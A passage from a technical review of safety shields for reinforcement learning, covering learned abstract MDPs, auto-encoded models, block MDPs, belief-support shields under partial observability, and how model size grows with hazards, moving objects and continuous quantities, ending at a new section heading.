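| CartPole | 4 | all inputs | 213 | 195 ± 18 |

The inputs are continuous, so no observation occurs twice, and without clustering the learned MDPs would have had between 210,000 and 560,000 states. The much smaller clustered models were still good enough to plan with. In Lunar Lander, the policy from the semi-manual version earned more reward than two of the three neural-network agents that the researchers compared it with. In Mountain Car, the policy did somewhat worse than the agent that had supplied the recordings, whose score was −110.

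This is good evidence that a few hundred states can be enough to control a continuous system. However, the inputs were at most eight numbers that already described positions, angles and speeds. Even with these inputs, the rocket landed successfully only 35% of the time with automatic features, compared with 81% with semi-manual ones, so good performance still depended heavily on human judgement about what matters.

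The aim was also task success rather than safety. Tappler and colleagues report that when the rocket failed to land, it hovered near the landing site instead of crashing. They judged this by watching the rocket, and they did not build a shield from the model.

Clustering raw images in the same way would probably miss the brick. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and the brick changes each of its 36 pixels by 0.5, the squared distance between otherwise identical images with and without the brick is 36 × 0.5² = 9. If a passing cloud darkens all 7,056 pixels by 0.04, the squared distance is 7,056 × 0.04² ≈ 11.3, so a barely noticeable change in light counts for more than the brick. A program needs another measure of similarity, and neural networks can learn one.

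### Networks that produce a finite MDP

Most neural networks that model an environment describe each situation with a vector of continuous numbers, so a shield has no finite list of states to analyse. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) introduces the variational auto-encoded MDP, a network that produces a finite MDP instead.

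Training starts from recordings of an agent that has already learned the task. One part of the network, the encoder, turns each observation into a short string of bits, and each possible string is an abstract state. Nine bits give 512 states, and 16 bits give 65,536. Other parts predict the next string and the reward, and reconstruct the observation from the string. Another part, called the distilled policy, imitates the agent's actions using only the string. Because bits jump between 0 and 1, they provide no useful gradient for training, so the network uses values in between during training and rounds them afterwards.

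The method assumes a known labelling function and copies its labels into reserved bits of each abstract state, so a crash and a non-crash can never share an abstract state. The network therefore does not have to discover which states are unsafe. Requiring a labelling function is much weaker than requiring an observation map. For example, a car with an impact sensor can label crashes even if it cannot recognize bricks. The encoder still has to learn the distinctions that matter before a crash.

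Early in training, the encoder often gives every observation the same string. A shield built on such a model would be useless. In CartPole, the encoder ended up using only two strings when the recordings were sampled in the ordinary way. Delgrange and colleagues countered this by rewarding the encoder for using many different strings and by sampling more often from recordings whose strings were rare.

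#### What the error bound covers

The method's main advantage over clustering is a measurable bound on the error. Let L be the transition loss, the average total variation distance between the model's distribution over the next abstract state and the true one. Let V(s) be the probability that an event such as a crash happens from situation s under the distilled policy, with an event t steps away counting γᵗ as much as an immediate one. Let V̄(φ(s)) be the model's figure for the corresponding abstract state. Then

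$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\left|V(s)-\bar V(\phi(s))\right|\le\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}$$

This bound resembles the earlier one, hε, with γ/(1 − γ) in place of the horizon h. But ε was the largest error in any situation, whereas L is an average over the situations that the distilled policy visits, which makes it much easier to measure. Running the policy for about 33,400 steps is enough to estimate an upper bound on L to within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence, regardless of how many pixels the observations have.

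Averages are a poor way to detect rare dangers, though. Suppose the encoder ignores the brick, and the model's prediction is completely wrong in the one image in a thousand where the brick is just ahead. This adds at most 0.001 to L. Another bound covers two particular situations that share an abstract state, but it multiplies the right-hand side by 1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂), where ξ(s) is the share of time the policy spends in situation s. If one of the situations takes up a thousandth of the policy's time, the multiplier is more than 1,000. With continuous observations, an exact situation can have probability zero, which makes the bound undefined, as Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) point out in *Deep SPI* about an earlier bound of the same form.

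The guarantee also applies only to the distilled policy. It is useful for checking a finished agent whose behavior will not change. A shield has to assess actions that the agent might take but usually doesn't, and the guarantee does not bound the model's error on those actions.

#### The size of the measured errors

*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) improved the training by including the transition loss in the objective. The earlier method reduced this loss only indirectly, by optimizing a related quantity. The new objective uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into another. The new method trained up to ten times faster and did not need the special measures against collapse.

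The new network also predicts the bits of the next string one after another, taking the previous bits into account. This corrects a flaw in the earlier network, which predicted each bit independently. Suppose an action leads to the goal half the time and to an unsafe state otherwise, and that one bit marks the goal and another marks unsafe states. An independent model gives a probability of 1/4 to being at the goal and unsafe at once, which is impossible, and 1/4 to being neither.

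The table shows the results on five control tasks and the bound they imply for γ = 0.99, the discount used in the experiments.

| Task | Possible abstract states | Measured transition loss | Bound on average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.40 | 40 |
| Mountain Car | 1,024 | 0.38 | 38 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 64 |
| Lunar Lander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 13 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 53 |

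Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so all five bounds are uninformative. Limiting the average error to 0.05 would require a transition loss of about 0.0005. The Lunar Lander model gave a discounted failure probability of 7%, but the theory allows the true probability to be very different.

The true losses are probably smaller than measured. The estimate is one minus the average probability the model assigned to the actual next state, so even a perfect model of a coin toss would score 0.5. Delgrange and colleagues also found that the distilled policies usually performed about as well as the originals, so the abstract states must have kept most of what the task required. But the bounds were the reason for preferring this method to clustering, and at these values they cannot support a safety claim.

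The observations in all of these experiments were lists of two to eight numbers, as in CASTLE, not images. On the tasks tried with both methods, CASTLE's models were also smaller, although the number of bits sets only an upper limit on how many states the network uses.

#### Learning the policy and the abstraction together

Later work by the group came closer to using images. In *Controller Synthesis from Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues trained the abstraction and the agent's policy together instead of imitating an already trained agent. Their agent had to cross a building while avoiding moving adversaries. It learned one policy for each of four exit directions, and a planner then used the learned models to choose a direction in each room.

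The agent's input was a stack of grids, one for each type of item, such as walls or adversaries. This input is high-dimensional and laid out like an image, but the perception problem is already solved, because a brick, for example, would be the only thing marked on its own grid.

With nine rooms and eleven adversaries, the agent reached its target in 55% of runs with one life and 70% with three. The same room models could be reused in larger buildings, where success ranged from 57% with 25 rooms to 3% with 49. The upper bounds on the transition loss were between 0.48 and 0.78, and the researchers describe their bounds as "quite conservative".

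The model's predictions were less accurate than one would expect from these success rates. For nine rooms and three lives, it predicted a discounted success value of 0.43, but the measured value was 0.01. Delgrange and colleagues consider the predictions consistent with the observations because each prediction lies between the measured discounted value and the undiscounted success rate. Much of the gap may come from the model underestimating how long the trip takes, since discounting greatly reduces the value of a late success. A success rate of 70% and a discounted value of 0.01 correspond to trips of roughly 400 steps. An error of this size would still matter for any specification with a deadline.

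### What each training objective can discard

An encoder that reduces an image to a few bits, or even a few hundred numbers, has to discard most of the image. Its training objective determines which information it can discard with little increase in loss.

An encoder trained for reconstruction, so that another network can redraw the image from its output, keeps whatever affects many pixels. Leaving out the brick adds 9 to the squared error in one image in a thousand, or 0.009 per image on average. Getting the brightness wrong by 0.04 everywhere adds 11.3 to the error in every image, over a thousand times as much. With limited capacity, the encoder will therefore keep clouds and shadows and lose the brick. With enough capacity it may keep both, but the abstraction is no longer small, because it distinguishes situations that differ only in their clouds.

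Another approach, an approximate form of bisimulation, trains the encoder to predict rewards and its own next output, which does not require it to encode clouds. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, tested this by replacing the backgrounds of simulated robot tasks with unrelated videos. The encoder learned to ignore the videos, and the agent still controlled the robots well. In a driving simulator, the encoder also learned to ignore clouds, weather and the time of day. A shield should ignore the weather only if the weather does not make the road slippery.

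Ideally, this objective keeps the brick whenever a crash reduces reward or has its own label. If the reward counts only progress and crashes have no label, the encoder can discard the brick. Even with a suitable penalty, the encoder learns only from what the agent does. If the agent always steers round the brick's part of the road for some other reason, images with and without the brick lead to the same rewards, so the encoder can still discard it.

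The *Deep SPI* paper demonstrates this failure with an agent that works from pixels. In a small maze, the agent randomly enters an upper corridor or, rarely, a lower one. Moving right at the end of either corridor earns 1 point. Moving up earns a large bonus in the upper corridor but a much larger penalty in the lower one. An agent that usually moves right gets the same reward in both places. PPO, a standard algorithm, learned to represent the two end cells almost identically. It then could not choose different actions in them, so it always moved right and earned about 4.8 points.

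This is aliasing between a safe situation and a dangerous one, caused by training rather than by a person's choice of labels. Delgrange and colleagues avoided it with DeepSPI, an algorithm that also learns to predict rewards and the next internal representation, and discourages large policy changes in any one update. Its encoder represented the two cells differently, and the agent earned about 8 by moving up only in the upper corridor.

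DeepSPI was also tested on 57 Atari games, with four stacked frames as input and a 30% chance of repeating the agent's previous action at each step. Overall, it scored higher than both PPO and PPO with the same prediction losses added in the usual way, and it predicted the next representation more accurately. These are the strongest results with images from this line of work. However, the representations are continuous, so they do not form a finite MDP, and a shield would need another way to check safety inside the latent model. Also, "safe" in the method's name means only that a new policy should not earn much less reward than the old one.

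The theory behind DeepSPI has the same problem with rare situations. Delgrange and colleagues give an example in which the agent almost never enters a harmful region, so errors there hardly affect the training losses. The model can then wrongly predict a high reward in that region, and an agent that relies on the model will go there. Their guarantee therefore covers only policies close to the one that collected the data. In one update, no action's probability may rise by a factor of 1/γ or more, which is an increase of about 1% for γ = 0.99. This limit is reasonable for gradual learning, but a shield has to judge an action before the agent has taken it often.

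CASTLE's automatic features keep information that helps predict the recorded agent's actions. If that agent brakes for bricks, information about bricks is useful. But if it also brakes for red lights, the features only need to indicate "brake", so both situations can end up in one cluster. The shield has to predict what happens if the agent does not brake, which may be very different in the two situations. If the recorded agent never learned to react to bricks, its actions carry no information about them.

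A variant predicts the action from the images before and after it. This encourages the encoder to keep what the agent can influence, such as the car's position in its lane, but not a brick that has just fallen from a lorry.

A more direct approach is to train a network to predict how soon a violation will occur. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) labels each recorded state with the number of steps until the next violation, up to a fixed horizon. The network learns to predict the distribution of this number, and the agent receives the prediction as an additional input.

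The motivating example is a gridworld in which an agent has to cross an island without entering the water. The agent received an image of the whole grid, with one of four layouts chosen at random in each episode. After early accidents, an ordinary agent gave low values to every position, whether or not it was near water, and ended up moving back and forth between a few tiles near the start. An agent that also received its true distance from the water learned to distinguish risky positions from safe ones and found the goal. Even with a simple image, reward alone did not teach the ordinary agent this distinction, and it became overly cautious.

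In that example, the distance came from the environment, not the trained network. The main experiments with the network used joint positions or distance-sensor readings, not camera images. In those tasks, agents given the additional input generally learned faster and had fewer violations.

This objective is better targeted to the brick than the others, because the brick shortens the time until an accident and clouds don't. It still needs recordings of accidents with bricks. The prediction also differs from a safety value, which assumes the safest behaviour after a given action. Mani and colleagues instead predict what happened to the agents in the recordings, without specifying an action. A narrow bridge that careless agents often fell from would look dangerous even if a careful agent could cross it without risk.

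### When every image reveals its hidden state

These methods do not guarantee that training will find the right abstract states, but theorists have identified conditions under which a program can find them. The best known is the block MDP, in which a small number of hidden states determine what happens, and each hidden state produces images at random from its own collection. The collections do not overlap, so each image comes from exactly one hidden state. A perfect observation map therefore exists for the program to learn.

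Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, showed how to learn hidden states from images. Their algorithm works forward through the episode. Once it can identify the hidden states at one step, it tries actions from them and trains a model to predict, from each resulting image, which state and action led to it. It then clusters images with similar predictions and treats each cluster as a hidden state at the next step. The amount of data required depends on the number of hidden states, actions and steps, and on how complicated the observation map is, but not on the number of possible images.

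This is the best theoretical support for the claim that a small model is learnable from high-resolution images. The conditions are demanding, however.

One requirement is that the agent can reach every hidden state reasonably often. For a safety model, these include the states just before an accident, which the algorithm deliberately explores. The objection that accidents have to happen first therefore applies here too.

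The algorithm also requires different hidden states to differ noticeably in which states and actions tend to come before them. Suppose a brick appears with probability 0.001 whatever the car did before. Seeing the brick then gives no information about the previous state and action, so the algorithm puts images with and without it in one cluster. The brick affects what happens next, but the training signal depends only on what happened before. A program that compared what follows each image could separate them, if it had enough examples.

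The block assumption also fails on real roads. A brick may be hidden behind a lorry, and black ice can look like wet asphalt, so the hidden state can't always be determined from the image. A block MDP also draws each image independently given the hidden state, but clouds, parked cars and dirt on the lens persist from one image to the next, even when they have no effect on safety. To fit the definition exactly, the hidden state would have to include them, and it would no longer be small.

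Simple hidden dynamics alone are not enough either. In *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics*, Amortila, Foster and colleagues (2024) studied environments that may have very many hidden states, but whose states follow a regular pattern that makes learning easy for a program that observes them directly. They proved that for most of the patterns theorists had studied, learning can require an intractable amount of data once the program receives rich observations such as images. A faster computer would not remove this difficulty.

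The negative result from Amortila and colleagues does not apply when there are only a few hidden states, so it matters what "concisely" means in the conjecture. A list of a hundred abstract states may be learnable from images under block assumptions, but a model that is concise only because a short formula describes it, such as the laws of motion for a dozen cars, may not be. Amortila and colleagues also found other conditions that make learning possible, including one where the program observes the hidden states afterwards. A test track that records every vehicle's true position could provide such data during training.

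### Data gathered through an abstraction

Even a good learned abstraction makes probabilities harder to estimate. Hoeffding's inequality and the Clopper–Pearson interval assume that repeated tries of an action are independent and have the same outcome probabilities. Starre, Loog and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations*, point out that these assumptions can fail when a program records only abstract states. Situations that share an abstract state may have slightly different probabilities, and which one the agent meets next depends on what has already happened.

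Suppose a car makes ten trips and brakes 100 times on each, always from the same abstract state. Each trip has a 10% chance of being icy. The car skids half the time it brakes on ice and never on a dry road, so the long-run skid rate is 5%. All 100 braking attempts on a trip share the same road conditions, so only the ten trips are independent. The chance that none of them is icy is 0.9¹⁰, about 35%, and in that case the estimated skid rate is exactly zero. If all 1,000 attempts were independent, the standard error would be about 0.7 percentage points, and an estimate near zero would be almost impossible.

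Starre and colleagues repair the analysis with inequalities for martingales, which are sequences whose next change averages zero given everything that has happened so far. Let pᵢ be the true probability of skidding in the exact situation of the i-th try, and let Xᵢ be 1 if the car skids and 0 otherwise. The tries may depend on each other, but Xᵢ − pᵢ still averages zero given the past. For a fixed number of tries n, it follows that

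$$\Pr\left(\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}X_i-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\right|\ge t\right)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

This bound is as tight as Hoeffding's inequality for independent trials. With n = 1,000, the two averages are within 4.3 percentage points of each other with 95% confidence. However, the quantity being estimated is now the average probability over the situations the agent happened to meet, which can differ from the probability in any one of them.

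If all situations that share an abstract state have skid probabilities within 2 percentage points of each other, the estimate is within 6.3 points of each situation's true probability. Starre and colleagues used this kind of argument to extend the guarantees of R-MAX, a classic algorithm that learns a model while exploring, to an agent that observes only abstract states. They describe this as the first such guarantee for learning a model through an abstraction.

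On the ten trips, by contrast, the probabilities within one abstract state range from 0 to 50%. The inequality still holds. If no trip was icy, every pᵢ was zero, so the estimate of zero is correct for those tries but wrong for the next icy trip. The repair therefore handles dependent data but not aliasing, and it needs an abstraction that groups only states already known to be similar.

That requirement is hard to meet when a network or a clustering algorithm forms the groups. CASTLE applies IOALERGIA's statistical test to clusters of observations without bounding how much the members of a cluster differ. The confidence levels for auto-encoded MDPs also rest on Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes independent draws, but successive steps of an episode are not independent.

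## What makes the abstract model grow

A camera's resolution does not directly affect how many states an abstract MDP needs. Scarbro and colleagues modeled a taxiing robot with only 15 states, although its camera images had 76,800 pixels. Images from a full high-definition camera would have 27 times as many pixels, and the model would still have 15 states.

Adding a fact that matters for safety increases the number of states in the abstract model. If the facts have k₁, k₂, …, kₙ possible values and every combination can occur, the model needs k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ states. Recording whether the taxiway is wet would double the robot's model from 15 states to 30. Adding ten such yes-or-no facts to the original model would bring it to 15,360 states, and adding twenty would bring it to almost 16 million.

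Figures in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) show this growth on a simulated motorway, where a shield makes a car keep 20 metres from other vehicles. With two lanes and a fixed speed, the shield's lookup table had 358 entries. Letting the car change speed raised this to 3,553. Adding a third lane instead raised it to 8,355, and making both changes raised it to 232,216.

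A better camera can still change the model indirectly. If it shows ice or a pedestrian from farther away, a designer can add distinctions that the shield could not use before. A better camera can also make the model smaller, because a shield that cannot observe a fact may have to track every possibility.

### Moving objects

If an agent shares a space of 100 cells with four other moving bodies, and each of the five can be in any cell, there are 100⁵, or 10 billion, joint positions. A sixth body raises this to a trillion. The Pac-Man model of Jansen and colleagues grows in this way, and it also records whose turn it is to move, which multiplies the total by the number of bodies.

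To avoid analysing all the ghosts at once, Jansen and colleagues consider each one separately. A model of Pac-Man and one ghost on 100 cells has only 10,000 joint positions, so four such models have 40,000 in total. Each model gives the lowest achievable probability that its ghost catches Pac-Man after a given action. The researchers then combine these probabilities with the inclusion–exclusion principle, which for four independent events gives

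$$p=1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3)(1-p_4)$$

If each ghost poses a 5% risk, the combined risk is 18.5%.

The formula assumes that one ghost's success is statistically independent of another's. Ghosts that coordinate would break this assumption, but for any fixed way of playing, the chance that at least one ghost catches Pac-Man still cannot exceed the sum of the separate risks, here 20%.

More seriously, each calculation lets Pac-Man choose the best escape from one ghost and ignore the others. Suppose he is in a corridor with an exit at each end, and a ghost enters from each side. He could escape either ghost alone by running the other way, so both models give a risk of zero. Any way of combining them also gives zero, although the ghosts are certain to catch him.

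The measured results do get worse as ghosts are added. The table shows how often Pac-Man won during 300 training games.

| Maze | Ghosts | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

The mazes also differ in size, so the number of ghosts is not the only possible cause. Jansen and colleagues blame the short horizon, but separate models would miss a trap like the one in the corridor at any horizon. The shield still raised the average score in the largest maze from −129 to 340.

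Modelling Pac-Man and two ghosts together would reveal the corridor trap. With 100 cells, this requires a million joint positions for each pair of ghosts, or 6 million for all six pairs. It would still miss a trap that needs three ghosts.

### Continuous quantities

Speeds, angles and battery charge vary continuously, so a program has to divide each into bins. With 20 bins each, two quantities give 400 cells and six give 20⁶, or 64 million. Halving the bin width for all six multiplies the number of cells by 64.

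Wide bins reduce the number of states but can make the shield useless. A sound shield may count a cell as safe only if some action leads from every point in it to safe cells. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a body that circles an obstacle at a constant distance and never hits it. On a 4-by-4 grid, the cells that overlap the obstacle are unsafe from the start. Neighbouring cells contain positions from which the body moves into an unsafe cell, so they become unsafe too, and this repeats until no safe cells are left.

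Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, built a shield for a simulated Earth-observing satellite. The shield had to keep the battery charge above 20% and the reaction wheels, which turn the satellite, below a maximum speed. Fully describing a spacecraft takes thousands of variables, but their model used only six: power, wheel speed, the rate of rotation about each of three axes, and the pointing error relative to the sun. Their program learned from simulated data how these six change in one minute. It then built an interval MDP whose ranges allow for learning errors, random disturbances and the width of the cells.

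The model had 51,450 states, equivalent to about six bins per dimension, and took 17 hours to build. Even if build time grew only in proportion to the number of states, a model with 20 bins per dimension would take more than two years to build.

The shield was designed to keep the satellite safe for the next two minutes. It could guarantee this in 59.6% of the states, while in 20.4% no action had such a guarantee. It did much better than this suggests when the researchers simulated 1,000 satellites that chose their actions at random. Every satellite lasted the full ten orbits with the shield, whereas all of them failed well before that without it.

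When Reed and Lahijanian required safety for all time instead, their algorithm found no safe actions. They think this is probably because the six quantities leave out too much. For example, the model includes wheel speed but not its direction. Adding quantities could solve this, but each one would multiply the number of cells again. They list this "curse of dimensionality" as a remaining limit of their method.

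#### Changing the coordinates

Brorholt and colleagues found that a grid can be much coarser if its coordinates suit the way the system moves. In one of their examples, an agent has to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it when it is at least four metres up. A grid over the ball's height p and velocity v needed 520,000 cells, and the shield took 19 minutes to compute. The researchers then replaced the height with the ball's mechanical energy,

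$$E=mgp+\tfrac12mv^2$$

where m is its mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. Height and velocity change constantly during flight, but energy changes only when the ball bounces or the agent hits it. A ball in flight therefore stays in the same energy bin. The new grid needed 650 cells, and the computation took 1.3 seconds.

| System | New coordinates | Cells before | Cells after |
|---|---|---|---|
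| Bouncing ball | energy and velocity | 520,000 | 650 |
| Satellite among obstacles | angle and distance from centre | 176,400 | 27,300 |
| Pole on a moving cart | angle and adjusted angular velocity | 900 | 400 |

The researchers used their knowledge of physics to choose the coordinates for the ball and the satellite. For the pole, they computed a rough shield with only three steps of lookahead, then fitted a curve to its boundaries. This method needed no special insight, but it reduced the size of the abstract model the least.

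A poor choice of coordinates can make the result worse. If the ball's coordinates are energy and height instead of energy and velocity, every cell becomes unsafe, because energy and height do not determine whether the ball is rising or falling. All three grids had only two dimensions, so these results do not show how much a change of coordinates would shrink a six-dimensional grid. A reduction as large as the ball's would turn 64 million cells into 80,000.

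Leaving out variables also shrinks the abstract model in the pole example. The cart's position and speed do not matter for keeping the pole upright, so the shield needs only the pole's angle and angular velocity. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets users omit such variables. The program fixes each omitted variable at its initial value, and the researchers warn that this can make the shield unsound. If a user omitted the variable for ice from a model that starts on a dry road, the shield would treat every road as dry.

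### Facts hidden from view

A shield may also have to allow for things that the camera cannot currently show. Suppose a child walks behind a row of parked vans that hides 20 cells of pavement. The shield no longer knows which cell the child is in, but it can keep a list of the cells where the child could be. In general, the set of all states consistent with the history so far is called the belief support. After action a and observation z, the old set B leads to the new set

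$$B'=\{s' : P(s,a)(s')>0 \text{ for some } s\in B,\ \text{and } z \text{ is possible in } s'\}$$

The program adds every cell the child could have reached in one step and removes those that the new image rules out.

Twenty cells have 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 non-empty subsets, so tracking where one hidden child could be might multiply the model's size by about a million. With 40 cells, the factor would be more than a trillion. But many of these subsets may never occur. If the cells where the child could be always form an unbroken stretch of pavement, there are only 20 × 21 / 2 = 210 possible subsets for 20 cells. The exponential figure is a worst case, and the real number depends on how hidden things move and what the camera can rule out.

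In *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) developed a method for computing shields for partially observable MDPs (POMDPs) from belief supports. They require the agent to avoid every bad state with certainty and to reach its goal with probability 1. Meeting this requirement depends only on which transitions are possible, because even a 0.01% chance of entering a bad state violates it. The shield can therefore use a finite number of belief supports instead of an infinite number of probability distributions, and nobody has to estimate the transition probabilities.

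A shield based on belief supports cannot allow even small risks, because a belief support contains no probabilities. On the icy road, it would never let the car approach the lorry while ice remained possible, however unlikely.

#### Testing these shields

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2023), Carr, Jansen and colleagues tested such shields with deep reinforcement learning in six small gridworlds. The agent had to avoid or intercept moving robots in some, and get past static obstacles or manage its fuel in others. The observations were short symbolic signals, not images.

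Unshielded agents trained with REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm, violated the safety specification in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, while shielded agents never violated it. Giving an unshielded agent the belief support as an extra input did not make it safe, because it still had to learn from accidents which actions were dangerous. The theory predicts the shield's perfect record, since the researchers gave it a correct list of possible transitions.

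Computing these shields is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the computation time grows exponentially with the size of the model. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) gives timings for a gridworld with hidden traps. The agent does not know exactly where it starts or how far each move will take it, and it observes only whether it is in a trap, at the exit or neither.

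| Grid | States | Time for one shield | States per part | Time for shields in parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 37 | 1 s | 26 | 2 s |
| 10 × 10 | 101 | 598 s | 50 | 55 s |
| 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
| 20 × 20 | 401 | more than 100,000 s | 145 | 1,605 s |

The computation of a single shield for a model with 401 states had not finished after more than 27 hours. By contrast, Jansen and colleagues routinely analysed Pac-Man models with about a million states, because the positions of the ghosts were always known. When some facts are hidden, the number of states in the underlying environment can therefore greatly understate how hard the computation is.

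The last two columns show the results of dividing the environment into parts. For the traps, Carr and colleagues used the four quadrants of the grid. For tasks with a moving opponent, they used 16 parts, one for each combination of the agent's quadrant and the opponent's. Each part has its own shield. If the current state could be in more than one part, the agent may take an action only if the shields for all of those parts allow it.

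A part also includes the states just across its border, but treats them as ones the agent never leaves. The neighbouring shield handles what happens beyond the border. This works only if that shield has a safe way to continue from every entry point, so the method includes these points among the neighbour's possible starting states.

Carr and colleagues describe the environments as two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could handle, but their state counts show a smaller improvement. In each of the four kinds of gridworld they tested, the largest environment of known size that they solved in parts had 1.6 to 5 times as many states as the largest they solved whole. One larger environment had no state count because building its full model took too long. The number of possible belief supports may have grown far more than the number of states, but they do not report it.

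Agents with divided shields had no safety violations either. They reached the goal in 75% of training runs, compared with 90% with a single shield and 25% with no shield. The researchers chose the divisions by hand to fit each gridworld and suggest automating this in future.

### What memory can and cannot recover

The child behind the vans was visible earlier, so a shield with memory can allow for the child even when the current image shows only vans. Each yes-or-no fact that the shield has to remember can double the number of states. Models learned from experience can acquire this kind of memory through determinisation. The number of states need not grow with how long the shield has to remember a fact, though. In one example from the 2023 paper, the agent sees either an orange or a blue signal early on and much later has to choose an action that depends on it, and one bit of memory is enough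 however long the wait.

If black ice looks exactly like wet asphalt in every image, both possibilities stay in the belief support, and neither a longer memory nor a larger model can rule one out. One solution is to add a sensor, such as a thermometer or a device that measures wheel slip. Its reading would let the shield tell the two roads apart, but would also add a fact to the model.

Sometimes an agent can take an action to get information that it would otherwise need another sensor for. In one of the gridworlds from 2023, the agent tries to evade a robot that it can see only when the robot is nearby, but it can scan the whole grid instead of moving. When the set of possible robot positions grew too large, the shield blocked moves to the south and east, and the agent scanned. Similarly, a driver could find out whether the road is slippery by braking gently while the lorry is still far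 away.

If neither a sensor nor a test is available, the shield has to assume the worst. This adds no states, but it can make the shield very conservative. A small model by itself therefore doesn't prove that few facts matter, because the designer may have left out one that the camera cannot show.

### Whether a local model is enough

One reply to these calculations is that a shield only needs to model whatever could harm the agent within the next few steps, not a whole city. Jansen and colleagues did this in Pac-Man by computing the shield separately for each state and ignoring ghosts too far away to reach him within the horizon.

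Suppose Pac-Man and four ghosts each move one cell per step on an open grid. A ghost more than 2h cells away cannot reach him within h steps. With a horizon of two steps, 41 cells are in range. Each ghost is either in one of these cells or out of range, so there are 42⁴, or about 3.1 million, arrangements, no matter how large the map is. With a horizon of ten steps, there are 841 cells and about 500 billion arrangements. The size of a local model therefore does not depend on the size of the map, but it still grows with the number of nearby moving objects, and a longer horizon brings more of them into range.

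An experiment in a simulated warehouse supports the reply. An agent drove one of several forklifts, and the most dangerous area was near the exit, where they all had to deliver packages. Jansen and colleagues shielded only the crossings nearest the exit. Without a shield, the agent completed 16% of its runs. It completed 31% with two crossings shielded and 71% with eight. Shielding more crossings made little further difference, so modeling a small area was enough to avoid most of the failures that a shield could prevent.

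The reply is weaker when a danger becomes unavoidable long before it is visible. Suppose a train travels at 40 metres per second and can slow down by at most 0.8 metres per second every second. It needs 40² / (2 × 0.8) = 1,000 metres to stop. If its camera can recognize a stalled wagon only from 200 metres away, the train will still hit it at about 36 metres per second, even if it brakes immediately.

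Earlier information would not be enough without a longer horizon. Suppose trackside equipment reports the wagon in time, but the shield looks only ten seconds ahead in steps of one second. If the train keeps its speed for one second and then brakes as hard as possible, it travels 368 metres in those ten seconds. The shield therefore allows full speed until the wagon is 368 metres away, although the train needs 1,000 metres to stop. The horizon would have to be at least 50 seconds.

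The model for this danger can still be small. It needs only the train's speed and its distance from the wagon. Dividing speed into bins of one metre per second and distance into bins of ten metres would give about 4,000 states. The longer horizon adds computation time but no states. The shield's problem is that it needs information about the track ahead that a sensor on the train cannot provide.

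Without trackside information, the shield would have to allow for a wagon standing just beyond the visible track. To be able to stop within 200 metres, the train could travel at no more than about 18 metres per second, less than half its normal speed.

A shield can also make local decisions if someone has already identified the points of no return. Heck and colleagues explain that shields for absolute safety can guarantee safety for all time with a simple check at each step. The shield only has to keep the agent inside the set of states from which it can stay safe forever. Finding that set requires a model of everything that could eventually cause harm, but checking whether the next step stays inside it doesn't.

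### How compactly a shield can be represented

After analysing a large model, a program can often store the result in much less space, because neighbouring states tend to permit the same actions. *Uppaal Coshy* merges neighbouring cells that permit the same actions into rectangular regions. For a slightly different version of the bouncing ball, it reduced a shield from 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 regions, though part of this reduction was easy because half of the cells represented a ball that had already stopped. With energy and velocity as coordinates, the grid had 1,300 cells, which the software reduced to 79 regions.

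Rieder and colleagues looked for a form that people could understand. They used decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the nearest vehicle is less than ten metres away. A first tree sorts states into four groups:

- safe, where every action has an acceptable risk
- critical, where only some actions do
- dangerous, where none do
- unsafe, where a violation has already happened

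For a critical or dangerous state, a second tree shows which actions the shield permits. If someone asks why an action is not allowed, the program also lists likely sequences of events leading from that action to an accident.

| Environment | Entries in lookup table | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in first tree | Average nodes in second tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
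| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45 |
| Taxiing aircraft | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

These trees reproduce the shield exactly, so the savings involve no approximation. If the 555-node tree were perfectly balanced, nine questions would be enough to determine the permitted actions in any of the 232,216 cases. This is perhaps the best evidence that safety-relevant information can be concise. It also suggests that a vision system might only need to answer the questions on the current path through the tree, rather than recognize every detail of the abstract state.

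However, the program can build the tree only after it has computed the whole lookup table from a given MDP, so a compact tree does not make the original analysis any easier. The trees are also small partly because of questions that people supplied, such as how far away the nearest hazard is. Rieder and colleagues plan to generate such questions automatically. Their experiments used exact values from the model, so they do not show how accurately a program could answer these questions from images.

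## Checking safety in learned latent models instead

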